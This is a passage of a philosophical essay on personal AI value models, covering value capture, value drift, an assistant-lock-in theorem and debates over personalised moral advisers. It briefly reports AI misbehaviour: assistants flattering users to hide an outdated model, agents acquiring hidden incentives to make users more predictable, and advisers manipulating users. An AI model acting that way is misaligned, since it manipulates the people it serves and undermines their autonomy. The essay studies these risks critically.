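Nguyen considers three possible harms of value capture. It might reduce people's autonomy, but he is undecided about this because even very autonomous people get many of their values from others. Explicit statements of values might also leave out too much of what people care about. He argues at length for the third harm, that values designed for institutions fit individual lives badly.

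Nguyen's argument relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks that people discover which goals suit them by living with them for a while. Feelings such as interest, enjoyment, boredom and dread are evidence of whether a goal fits. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs and do them with as much control as he could, and he came home feeling restored. Someone who keeps taking a goal as given never makes that adjustment. Nguyen compares their position to clicking "agree" on a software licence, which is real consent but gives no say over the terms.

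Institutions can't easily offer goals that people can adjust. The historian Theodore Porter describes how the English once measured land in hides, each enough to support an average family. A hide covered more land where the soil was poor, so only people who knew the district could say how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant official, but a family can't tell from the acreage whether the land would support them. Step counts and citation rates are like acres in that they work across an institution because nobody can redefine them locally.

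People still internalize simplified measures because they are easy to understand and explain. Warnings may not help much. The committee behind the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, published it with a long report on how much the ranking oversimplified. Governments largely ignored the report and competed to rank higher, although doing so brought no concrete reward.

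Nguyen's argument is about consequences, and he accepts that the trade is sometimes worth making, as with shared targets for vaccination or carbon emissions. He has good evidence from sociologists and anthropologists that capture by rankings happens. He also claims that people live better when they adjust their own values, but here he relies on Millgram's theory and on examples like his climbing. These make the claim plausible but don't show how large the benefit is.

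### What *The Score* adds

In his 2026 book, *The Score*, Nguyen keeps the three conditions and applies them to himself. An excerpt, *What's Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization*, describes two websites that rank philosophy departments and journals by prestige but have no official authority. He had gone into philosophy to ask whether morality was objective and whether art mattered, but he spent years writing narrow technical articles because those did well in the rankings. Capture gave him a new value as well as simplifying an old one. Before he saw the lists, he had wanted the respect of a few philosophers he admired. Afterwards he wanted the average respect of the whole profession, which he had never cared about.

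The book also explains why people may not notice that they had a choice. In *Objectivity Laundering*, another excerpt, Nguyen describes how a calculation can hide a value judgement. A 1948 cost-benefit analysis for the US National Park Service priced the enjoyment of a visit at 12.5 cents a day, and the rest was arithmetic. Substituting something measurable for something that isn't can also hide a value judgement. Professional wine tasters score wines without food, because a wine that is superb with roast chicken may be dull with steak. A drinker who buys by the score has accepted, probably without knowing it, a standard that ignores how well a wine goes with dinner.

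Nguyen loves games, although they also have crude scores. In Tanner Humanities Center's podcast interview *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, he says the vital difference is that people can stop playing a game, switch to another or change the rules, while a student can't opt out of a grade average. He is more critical of metrics in the book than in the paper. In a passage that brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026) reproduces, he writes that people can't keep the useful part of metrics and discard the restrictive part, because the pressure to standardise is part of how metrics work. This is hard to reconcile with the man who tries a step counter for three months and then takes it off. The claim is more convincing about grades, which other people impose and use, than about a device that its owner can stop wearing.

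### Does the account reach a model of one's own values?

Nguyen objects to adopting values "off the rack", but a model of one person's values is supposed to be tailored to that person. How well tailored it is depends on the kind of model.

| Model | What the owner supplies | What comes from outside | How the owner can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement | Answers, and as much of the wording as they like | Sometimes the questions and a first draft | Edit any sentence |
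| Value profile | Ratings of 57 descriptions | The nineteen values, the descriptions and the scoring rule | Answer again, but not add a value |
| Style code | Choices between pictures | The pictures on offer and the image generator | Rate more pictures, but not read or edit the code |
| Digital twin | Writings, answers and corrections | A language model trained on other people's text | Correct it, if the design makes corrections last |

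Nguyen identifies two problems, outside origin and scale. To show the effect of scale alone, he describes a slightly fictionalised campaign at his own university. Humanities staff wanted creative colleagues with varied intellectual interests. They settled on asking for 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour, because a changing group of representatives could track those figures for years. The campaigners chose these targets themselves, but still lost some of what they wanted because the goals had to be usable by a large group. Nguyen calls this "value swamping".

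A value profile has both problems, since psychologists wrote the list and designed it for use across many cultures. A score of +0.8 for tradition looks like a fact about a man, though it depends on where Schwartz chose to divide the circle of values. A statement that someone writes for their own use needn't have either problem. Nguyen, for example, has a rule to exercise every day until he gets a "pleasant, warm, cheerful feeling". No institution could administer that rule, but he could include it unchanged in a personal model. This seems to me the best reason to doubt that his argument about standardised content covers every value model.

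His argument about adjustment is harder to answer. Suppose Mara gets an assistant that has learned what she likes to watch, alone and with her daughter, and gives every film a match score out of 100. At first she uses the scores to draw up a shortlist. A year later she turns down any friend's recommendation that scores below 80, and sits through films that bore her because they scored 95. She would still say she loves slow, strange films. The scores came from her own choices, but she now consults them to apply her taste, and ignores the boredom that Millgram thinks she should learn from. An assistant that kept learning could correct itself if she switched the film off, but if she finishes it because of the score, the assistant may treat that as evidence that the score was right.

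Mara's assistant meets the second condition because it states a score. A style code meets it less clearly. Nobody can read one and adopt its contents, though its owner might still stop making pictures in any other style. With low-rank reward models, other people's choices also determine which features a person's weights can apply to. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also warns that users of AI assistants in general could drift from the many things they originally cared about towards thin objectives that are easy to optimise. It presents this as a risk to design against, and Nguyen's documented cases concern public rankings and institutional measures. How often personal models capture their owners is therefore still unknown.

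### Weak will and simple rules

Many people buy a Fitbit because they know they won't walk enough without one. Defenders of gamification, the use in ordinary life of game-like features such as points, say that such devices increase people's control over their lives. Nguyen accepts that they can, and that people need simple rules in the rush of daily life. But he replies that choosing a goal freely doesn't make it fit the person who chose it.

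In *The Value of Value Capture* (2021), a reply to Nguyen's earlier book *Games: Agency as Art*, Ridge argues that a badly fitting value is sometimes what a person needs. Ridge imagines someone who enjoys wine but is at high risk of alcoholism. If each drink carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off a disastrous relapse, any single glass might be worth the risk, but over 1,000 glasses the chance of at least one relapse is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The drinker would do better to believe that she must never drink, even though the belief is false and an occasional glass would be ideal. An app that counts her sober time to the minute and awards chips at milestones may help her keep believing it. Ridge concludes that a value can be inaccurate without making a person's life go worse.

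This is a real exception, and it also applies to the later argument about adjustment. Millgram would have people learn from experiences like a pleasant evening with one glass of wine, but here they would learn the wrong lesson. However, the case depends on a harm that is unlikely on each occasion and large in total. Few of the questions people might use a value profile to answer, such as whether to move to another city, involve that kind of harm. Ridge accepts Nguyen's caution as a general rule, and mentions evidence that an all-or-nothing belief can backfire when people who slip once assume that all is lost and start binge drinking.

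The draft reply objects that Nguyen is looking for reflection at the wrong time. A Fitbit owner reflected when she bought it, much as someone might decide once to eat the same breakfast every day. The draft suggests that this arrangement is harmless if she adopted it willingly and checks from time to time that her reasons still hold. The second requirement is very close to Nguyen's reflective control, so an owner who meets it probably wasn't captured. The remaining disagreement is about how often people check. Nguyen reports hearing from many people who put on a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten the larger goal. The draft also says there are good grounds to worry that people will avoid the effort of checking.

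The draft argues that Nguyen's objection should be stronger in one respect, because even a metric that captured someone's values perfectly could make a kind of slave of a person who tried to maximise it. Its example is the philosopher Susan Wolf's "moral saint", who spends every hour doing good and so never reads a novel or plays the oboe. If the draft is right, a perfect personal model would still be dangerous for an owner who always chose the highest-scoring option.

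### Telling a captured owner from one in control

Having a value model is not itself a sign of capture. Many people look at a personality profile once and forget it. Egerton (2025), in *The Gamification of Games and Inhibited Play*, quotes Nguyen's distinction between a design that offers points and a user who adopts them as a main motive. How people act when the model conflicts with something else they care about is better evidence of capture than what they say about their values, because in application capture they go on saying the same things.

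People who are in control of a measure will sometimes accept a worse score. According to 99% Invisible, Nguyen contrasts wanting the most subscribers with wanting to communicate, which requires subscribers but leaves a person willing to trade some of them away. He also told the podcast host Michael Easter about a friend who quit rock climbing because it lowered his step count. Someone in control can usually say when they last reviewed the measure and what would make them drop it, and they treat sore knees or a dull evening as a reason to reconsider it. If a walk feels wasted because the step counter's battery was flat, the number has probably become the point of walking.

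Two kinds of people can look captured when they aren't. A salesman who chases a target to pay the rent is responding to an incentive, and Nguyen says in the Tanner Humanities Center interview that such a person can still judge whether the target is worth pursuing. Ridge's drinker may refuse every exception because she knows that exceptions get her into trouble. To help tell whether they are captured, one could watch the salesman when no money is at stake and ask the drinker for her reasons when nobody is offering her a drink.

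Signs of capture are harder to see with a personal model, because a good one will mostly recommend what its owner would have chosen anyway. Designers could make them easier to detect by sometimes hiding the recommendation until the owner has chosen. If Mara disagrees with 15% of the hidden recommendations but overrides only 2% of the visible ones, seeing the recommendation is changing her choices. She may have good reasons to defer to it, such as having regretted her own choices. If the only reason she can give is the score, her deference looks much more like capture.

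## Does a model hold people to the values they had when it was made?

People's values change, so a model that was accurate when it was made may be out of date if someone is still using it ten years later. An out-of-date model holds a person to their old values only if it also influences them, through its advice or the options it offers. An old diary, for example, records what its writer cared about at nineteen but usually has no effect on what they do at forty. A model can hold someone to old values without value capture, because even advice that a person weighs carefully may be based on values they no longer hold.

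### Changes that past choices can't predict

A model could extrapolate some changes in a person's values, such as a growing dislike of crowds, but others are harder to predict. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Having a first child is the best-known example. A woman who has always put her career first can't tell from her past choices how much having a child will change that priority, and neither can a model trained on those choices. A model with data on thousands of other parents could make a forecast, but it would mostly describe new parents in general.

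People also try to acquire values they don't yet have, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. A woman who takes a class to learn to love classical music, for example, can't fully say why it is worth loving, because she doesn't hear its value yet. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a value she has still to grasp. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025), a paper on personalised AI advisers, quotes Callard's description of such reasons as having a "proximate face" that the person can see now and a "distal face" that only her later self will fully see. The woman's listening history might consist of pop songs and two symphonies she switched off halfway. A model would recommend more pop songs, which would match her present preferences.

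In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, argues that people whose values will change should choose by combining the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. For example, a man is deciding whether to accept a job abroad. His past self would have preferred staying by 4 points, his present self prefers it by 1, and the self he expects to become would prefer going by 5. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, staying gets 1.2 points and going gets 2, so he should go. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, staying gets 1.7 points and going gets 1, so he should stay. The answer depends heavily on the weights, and his future values may themselves depend on whether he goes.

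Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply this idea to AI assistants in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They point out that an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to a person's past selves and none to their future ones.

### How a model could slow someone down

An invented example shows how much the speed of updating matters. Without her assistant's advice, the importance a woman places on independence would rise by one point a year on a 100-point scale. Each year, the advice pulls her back by a tenth of the gap between her current score and the score in the assistant's model, and the model's score also moves towards hers by some share of that gap.

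Write g for the distance she would move on her own, a for the share of the gap by which the advice pulls her back, n for the share that the model closes, and d for the gap. Each year she moves by g − a·d and the model moves by n·d. The gap settles at the size where both move at the same speed:

g − a·d = n·d, so d = g / (a + n)

speed of both = g·n / (a + n)

With g = 1 and a = 0.1, starting from a perfectly accurate model, the results are as follows.

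| Share of the gap the model closes each year | Her long-run speed, in points a year | Distance she moves in 20 years | Long-run gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen model) | 0 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 18.1 | 1 |

Without the assistant's influence, she would move 20 points in 20 years. With a frozen model, she ends up stuck ten points from where she started, because at that distance the assistant pulls her back by a tenth of the gap each year, which cancels the one point she would otherwise gain. Updating the model quickly removes most of this pull. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody has measured the strength of the pull (*a*) for a real assistant.

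Under the formula for the gap, if the model closes a tenth of it each year, the model ends up ten points behind the woman when she ignores its advice, but only five points behind when the advice holds her back. A model looks more accurate the more it slows change in its owner, so a close match between the two is poor evidence that the model leaves its owner free to change.

### The lock-in theorem

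Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, who work at Google DeepMind, analysed a fuller version of the problem in which people adjust to changing circumstances. They represent a user's values as a point V in a space with many dimensions, and the assistant's model of them as a second point, M. A third point, E, stands for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. In the basic theorem there is one user with one assistant, and E moves at a constant velocity v. The user learns from experience at rate w, and the assistant pulls the user towards its model with strength α. The assistant updates the model at rate λ:

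dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

In the long run, the user trails behind E by a fixed distance:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

At the default settings in the paper's simulations (w = 0.05, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1), the user's values suit the conditions of 40 time steps ago, compared with 20 without the assistant's influence. Raising λ to 0.9 cuts the lag to about 22 steps. Faster updating can't bring it below 20, because it can only remove the delay that the assistant adds.

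The theorem concerns the pair's total error, which is the average of the user's and the assistant's squared lags, weighted by how often the user delegates tasks. This error rises with α whenever α is above zero, so under these assumptions any fixed amount of influence does some harm while conditions keep drifting.

The user in this model eventually moves as fast as the environment, but at a greater distance behind it, because the environment pulls harder as the lag grows. The woman in the simpler example slows down because she gets no extra push when she falls behind. A frozen model is worse in both cases. If λ is zero, the equations imply that the user moves at only a third of the environment's speed and falls further behind as long as the drift continues.

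Tomašev and colleagues also consider a society whose norms partly follow what its members value. When people's values change more slowly, so do the norms they are adjusting to, which the paper calls "double stagnation". If norms follow people as readily as people follow norms, society would move at half the speed of the outside pressures even without assistants. With assistants at the default settings, it would move at a third of that speed.

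Sudden changes can cause longer-lasting problems. In one simulation, conditions changed sharply at step 30 of 150. Users under weak influence (α = 0.1) were badly mismatched with the new conditions at first but soon recovered. Users under strong influence (α = 0.5) stayed mismatched, yet kept using their assistants heavily. Simulated users base their use of an assistant on how well it matches them, so they keep trusting one that has also failed to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

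Flattery worsens the trap by hiding how out of date the model is. Each value runs from −1 to 1, and at the default settings, a gap of 0.5 between user and model reduces the chance that the user will use the model to 29%. If flattery hid four-fifths of the mismatch's effect, that chance would be 78%.

### How far to trust the theorem

The mathematics shows what would follow if assistants pulled people towards their recorded values, but not whether they do. Tomašev and colleagues cite good evidence that AI can influence people. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, writing with an opinionated language model shifted users' views on policy. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that brief conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Neither result shows that AI pulls people towards their own past values.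 In the second, the AI moved people away from deeply held beliefs, so an influential assistant could speed up change as easily as slow it down.

The theorem also assumes that E is the right outcome. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that social change can be harmful, as when a country erodes human rights protections, and that an attachment to older values might then protect people. Similarly, an accountant whose colleagues are growing comfortable with fraud might be glad if an assistant reminded her what she thought of fraud when she joined.

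Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's influence when a user is far from E, the ideal values for their circumstances, and restoring it once the user has caught up. In the simulations, the assistant also has to update its model of the user faster during this period. Otherwise the outdated model pulls the user back toward their old values when the assistant's influence returns. A real assistant cannot measure a user's distance from E, so the researchers say designers would need a proxy.

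They also warn that rapid updating could make the system oscillate. If a model moved its estimate nine-tenths of the way toward what each new conversation suggested, one bad day could lead it to describe a teacher as no longer caring about teaching. Slower updating would avoid this mistake, but the model would take longer to reflect a real loss of interest.

### Models that keep learning

Defenders of personal models think these models could track changing values better than other AI advisers. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier proposals for assuming that a person's morality does not change. Some of those advisers would apply values that their designers had built in. Others would apply values that users had stated, and their advice would go wrong if a user's values changed but the statement was not updated. "Socratic" assistants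 would question users' reasoning instead, but Giubilini and colleagues think they rely too heavily on introspection. People often miss patterns in their own behaviour that close friends can see.

Giubilini and colleagues suggest that the self is fairly stable in the short and medium term but changes over longer periods, partly through the choices people make. They give the example of an environmentalist deciding whether to fly to see her distant family. She may not know before she chooses whether her carbon footprint or her family matters more to her, and her choice may help settle this.

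Their hypothetical adviser, iSAGE, is a language model trained on material that its user selects. This could include written reflections, social media posts, answers to ethical questionnaires, conversations about moral dilemmas and records of behaviour. Because the material covers past and present, iSAGE might show the environmentalist that she refused to fly five years ago but now flies to visit her parents every spring. Giubilini and colleagues leave open whether language models will be able to make such inferences well.

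Gwern's guardian angel is a more detailed plan for keeping a model up to date with its owner's values. The model would keep training as its owner writes, ask questions when unsure, and train on the answers too. It would also keep a log in time order, which developers could use to retrain or upgrade it at any time. Gwern thinks this avoids having to solve "value drift" in general, because the drift only has to stay slow and subtle enough not to matter much within one lifetime, and the model can ask its owner.

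This is a good answer for gradual changes, but the design could still miss a large one. A guardian angel queries its owner when its copies make different predictions, but copies trained on the same past may all predict an answer the owner would no longer give. Gwern also wants the questions to be frequent at first and then taper off to a few hard ones a day. If the owner had a child in the eighth year, some of those few questions would have to reopen matters that had seemed settled, such as whether work comes before family.

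A model retrained on the full log may still reflect the owner's old values, because if the owner changed last spring, twenty years of text would contain far more from before the change than after it. Developers would have to give recent entries more weight or make sure the model used the dates.

### Learning from choices the model has influenced

Even a model that updates every night can fail to detect that a person has changed if it has influenced the choices it learns from. Suppose Mara used to pick documentaries one time in ten and now likes them as much as any other kind of film. Her assistant, following its record, puts one documentary in every list of ten films. Since she no longer prefers other films, she picks from the list more or less at random, and so she still watches a documentary one time in ten. The record seems up to date, and more frequent updates won't help because her choices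 keep matching it.

The assistant could correct this error by recording what it offered as well as what she chose. If one in ten of the films it lists is a documentary, and so is one in ten of the films she chooses, that is what we would expect if she were indifferent to them. It is harder to correct for the assistant's influence on what she wants, as when she finishes a film only because of its match score. Tomašev and colleagues cite research by Krueger and colleagues suggesting that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make people's preferences more predictable. An assistant judged by its accuracy could improve its results by making its user more predictable, without learning anything more about them.

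Designers therefore need to collect some choices that the model has had little chance to influence. They could do this by hiding recommendations, which could also help to reveal value capture, by occasionally adding films at random, or by asking Mara what she wants before suggesting anything.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) gives researchers similar advice, though its concern is users' influence on the AI. It recommends that they ask a question before revealing which answer they favour, and compare a personalised account with a temporary one. If the two gave a woman different career advice, she would know that her history was affecting the answer, but she would still have to decide whether that history described her now.

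### Which self should an adviser serve?

Better data can't settle what an adviser should do when someone's wishes conflict with their long-term aims, a difficulty Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" preserves the values its user started with, but if it always did this, it would miss real changes. One that "chases the horizon" adjusts to whatever values or ideals the user has now, and always doing so would mean endorsing every passing excuse.

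Lang imagines an adviser that contains two models, one of the user as they are and one of the person they want to become. Its advice aims to help the user become more like that person, which is Lang's partial answer to whether it should serve the present self or the aspirational one. But the aspirational self may be vague, contradictory or romanticised, and it can change too.

Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian staying with a generous host who offers her a meat dish. Her adviser reminds her that she wants to return to vegetarianism, and she replies that this isn't who she is. If the two understand each other, there are three possible explanations:

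1. The adviser's models were wrong about her.
2. The models were right, but her values have changed.
3. The models are still right, and she is denying it out of weakness of will or because she doesn't know herself well.

A sincere and self-aware user could help the adviser tell the first two apart by saying either "I never cared about that", which suggests a mistake in the model, or "I no longer care about that", which suggests a change in the user's values. But someone who simply wants the meat might say either.

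Lang also draws on Callard's account of conflict. Some conflicts arise only because a person can't do everything. A visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a mountain hike and an orchestral concert, although she loves both. In other conflicts, one outlook leaves no room for the other. When the vegetarian thinks as a vegetarian, the taste of meat doesn't count as a reason at all, but at the dinner table it does. More deliberation won't settle the conflict, because she has no single point of view from which to weigh both outlooks.

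Lang would have the adviser support the outlook the user endorses on reflection, but only as a default. The other outlook may be a new value that the user doesn't yet understand. For example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that he is doing wrong. An adviser that treated Huck's conduct as a lapse and helped him live up to his stated principles would have made him worse.

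### Reasoning it out together

Lang proposes a remedy called "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user discuss an apparent change before the adviser revises its models. Suppose a user who has called himself a utilitarian, committed to doing as much good as possible, now finds the theory too demanding. The adviser might ask whether he ever really believed it, and how he felt about the suggestion that he give away his spare money. It might also ask whether he has faced similar demands before, and what makes this one different. He may turn out to believe something milder, such as that people must prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice.

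The user and the adviser both have to explain themselves. The user needn't prove that his new values are good, but he should give some reason to think his values have changed. The more sudden, significant and unexplained the change, the more evidence the adviser can ask for. It can't overrule him, but it can decline to revise its models. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed oneself is a sign of weakness of will, while feeling distant from the old ideal is a sign of real change. If the evidence is unclear, the adviser leaves its models as they are and waits.

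This resembles what a good friend might do, and it is better than either obeying every new wish or ignoring them all. But it places the greatest burden on people who may find it hardest to explain themselves. A new father can point to the birth of his child, and Lang accepts transformative experiences as grounds for a radical revision. The woman in the music class has much less to point to, because she expects to understand her reasons only later. Guilt can also mislead. Someone who has left a strict religion may feel guilty for years about things they no longer think are wrong, and Huck felt guilty about helping Jim.

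Leaving the models unchanged also, in effect, holds the user to the old ideal, because the adviser keeps pointing them towards it until the question is resolved. The adviser could avoid this by giving advice for both possibilities, or by giving none on the disputed point for a few months and then looking at what the user did.

### Queloz's objections

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) argues that personalisation fits poorly with the "asystematicity" of truth. As Lang explains the idea, moral and practical questions don't form a consistent system from which an adviser could work out each new answer. Lang also quotes Queloz's complaint that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". When Mara is torn between her job and her ailing mother, for example, she has no ranking of the two for a model to discover,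 and she is partly deciding what kind of person to be. Lang agrees that she can't delegate this decision, but replies that the objection works only against advisers that dictate an answer.

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, a commentary on Lang's proposal, Queloz (2025) makes a political objection based on the "liberalism of fear", the political theorist Judith Shklar's view that preventing the worst abuses of power matters more than achieving the greatest good. Queloz worries that advisers could manipulate people when power is unequal, and that the "co" in co-reasoning hides an inequality. In a dispute about what someone values, an adviser with perfect recall can tell her that she felt differently on "132 prior occasions" and that her present denial is an outlier. She would find this hard to answer even if the adviser were wrong.

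Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that strong evidence should be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives presented the same evidence, or the user found the pattern in her own journals, she would be right to take it seriously.

That is fair if the question is whether she used to hold the value, but if she says she has changed, she already accepts that she did. We would expect the 132 occasions whether she has changed since or is only having a weak moment, so they are little help in telling which. They may suggest that she doesn't change her mind often, which is a reason for some caution. It would be more useful to know whether she had disowned the value before and later come back to it. If most of the 132 occasions were conversations with the adviser, the adviser may have helped produce the pattern.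 Thirty friends who had seen her in different settings would be better evidence, partly because some of them might have noticed her changing.

Lang says that a properly personalised adviser would take in information only from its user, so outsiders would have little opportunity to manipulate it. Lang treats getting companies and governments to comply as a separate matter, and says compliance is hard to verify. Lang thereby concedes much of Queloz's worry, which is about the conditions in which people would actually use these advisers. A company that profits from a customer's habits has a reason to preserve them, and the customer might find it hard to tell a commercial nudge from a reminder of her own ideals.

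Queloz also fears that personal advisers will turn injustices into self-improvement projects. A warehouse worker who wants to be more patient with his children might get breathing exercises when his real problem is an unpredictable shift rota. Queloz proposes three constraints. Preventing domination should come first, the public should be able to contest the norms that advisers apply, and advisers should recognise civic burdens that nobody can avoid through personalisation.

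Lang accepts the first constraint and supports the second, with reservations about how much democratic control Queloz has in mind. Lang rejects the third, because an adviser that pushed civic commitments its user didn't share would no longer be personalised. On Lang's view, a worker who cared about politics would get help thinking about the rota politically. If he began to care only after the adviser had learned his values, he wouldn't get that help until it detected the change.

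## Does spelling out one's values clarify them or distort them?

Lang's co-reasoning, written statements and questionnaires all depend on users explaining what they care about. But putting a value into words or numbers may change it before any system has described the person. A woman who writes that she values independence may start turning down help, although she had really wanted a quiet house.

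### Reports and articulations

Values can seem like settled facts that a person reports more or less accurately. Economists often treat prices this way. According to MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics*, theories of valuation generally assume that what consumers will pay for a product reflects the pleasure they expect from it. If values are like that, a person may misstate them, but stating them doesn't change them.

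The philosopher Charles Taylor rejected this picture in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977). Someone choosing between a swim and lunch only has to ask which they want more. But people also judge their desires as noble or base, worthy or unworthy, which Taylor calls "strong evaluation", and they need words to do it. He describes a man who is struggling with his weight and sees the struggle as a matter of dignity. If somebody persuades the man that it is only a question of which course will satisfy him more, his fight for self-respect becomes a comparison of pleasures. What matters to him has changed, partly because he now describes it differently.

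Some descriptions of a person's values are better than others. Taylor thinks people begin with a confused sense of what is important, and that their words can distort it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) take from his later work a way of comparing two descriptions. The second is an "epistemic gain" if it corrects an error or omission in the first. Mara, for example, might describe phoning her ailing mother as a duty, and then notice that she also calls when there is nothing to arrange. Although neither phrase is a direct reading of her values, "keeping her company" is better because it covers the calls that "duty" leaves out.

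### Jams, courses and posters

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their choices with plausible theories because they have no direct access to the causes. These explanations can come easily. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly switched the jam or tea that shoppers had chosen for the one they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

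Wilson went on to test whether giving reasons changes the preferences themselves. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, according to the video journal JoVE. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had picked their university major. Then they all rated the jams. The ratings of students who had written about their majors had a correlation of 0.55 with the trained tasters' ranking, compared with 0.11 for those who had written about the jams.

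Agreement with experts is an odd test of a preference, since a student who likes cheap, sugary jam isn't making a mistake. The psychologists Newell and Shanks raise another doubt in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have relied on whatever was easiest to remember. In an early version of the study, participants who gave their reasons right after tasting each jam agreed with the experts more closely, but there were only five such participants.

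Wilson and Schooler's second study gave 243 students detailed information about nine psychology courses and used the ratings of students who had already taken the courses as the expert opinion. Some participants wrote down their reasons for wanting or not wanting each course. Others rated how much each piece of information inclined them towards the course. Both groups were less likely than the control group to register for the highly rated courses, and the effect was larger among those who had rated everything. Rating each fact seems to make people treat trivial and important facts more alike. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little?*, modified the procedure and found the same tendency. Their participants also said that they hadn't weighted the information as they should have, which is stronger evidence of distortion than a disagreement with experts. Someone who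 rates 57 descriptions one at a time in a value questionnaire is doing something similar, although no choice follows directly from it.

A third experiment measured how happy people were with what they had chosen. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest, the control group, answered questions about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and chose one to take home while nobody was watching. In the control group, 20 of 21 women took a painting (95%), compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons (64%).

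About 25 days later, a researcher telephoned the women to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a scale combining their answers, where zero was the average, the control group scored 0.26 and the group that had given reasons scored −0.26. Yet at the start, the women who gave reasons had, if anything, rated their chosen posters slightly higher than the control group did.

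Wilson and colleagues think the good points of the humorous posters were easier to put into words. The women listed an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although the control group clearly preferred the paintings. The weighted sums used in low-rank reward models show how this could reverse a choice. Suppose a painting scores 0.9 for atmosphere and 0.3 for wit, and a cat poster scores 0.2 and 0.9. A woman who weights atmosphere at 3 and wit at 1 prefers the painting by 3.0 to 1.5. If wit is easier to explain, and giving reasons swaps her weights, she prefers the cat poster by 2.9 to 1.8. Once the poster is on her wall, she stops explaining her choice, her old weights return, and she prefers the painting again. A value model built from her written reasons would have recorded the temporary weights.

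The sample was small, and one result fits this account poorly. Among the women who took a painting, those who gave reasons were also less satisfied than the controls (−0.10 against 0.23). A switch to the cats can't explain this difference. The women who gave reasons may have picked the wrong painting, or the difference may be due to chance.

The experiments also don't show that people choose better without thinking. A related theory held that a period of distraction improves complex decisions because the unconscious mind keeps working on them. In an early experiment, 60% of people picked the best of four fictional cars after being distracted, compared with 25% after deliberating. Many researchers couldn't repeat the result, according to The MIT Press Reader. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they deliberated, were distracted or answered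 at once.

### Orderly numbers from an arbitrary start

When people state their values in numbers, an arbitrary number they have just considered can also affect their answers. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports an experiment in which business students were offered goods such as wine, chocolates and computer equipment. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each item at that price, and then named the most they would pay. Although these digits are essentially random, students with numbers in the lowest fifth offered an average of $8.64 for one bottle of Côtes du Rhône, while those in the highest fifth offered $27.91.

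The offers were nonetheless orderly. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same researchers, explains that once people have valued one thing, they scale their other valuations sensibly against it. Anyone who saw only one student's prices would find consistent preferences. Ariely and colleagues call this an "illusion of order", and they found that experience with a product didn't weaken the effect. According to the MIT Media Lab, preferences are malleable until a person's first decision and largely fixed afterwards. If that is right, a model of someone's values can record an arbitrary first valuation and then bind the person to it, and the model's consistency over time would not be evidence that the first valuation was meaningful.

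Later work suggests the effect is less dependable than these figures imply. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) and found very weak anchoring with common market goods and none with simple lotteries.

Even at full strength, the effect would distort some value models more than others. The random digits shifted the general level of a student's prices but mostly left the comparisons between goods intact. Schwartz's relative scoring would remove a shift that raised every rating equally. But a woman who writes "I should give 10% of my income away" is stating an absolute figure, which relative scoring can't correct. If the form had suggested 2%, she might have written 3% and then worked out a coherent budget around it.

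### Evidence from medical decisions

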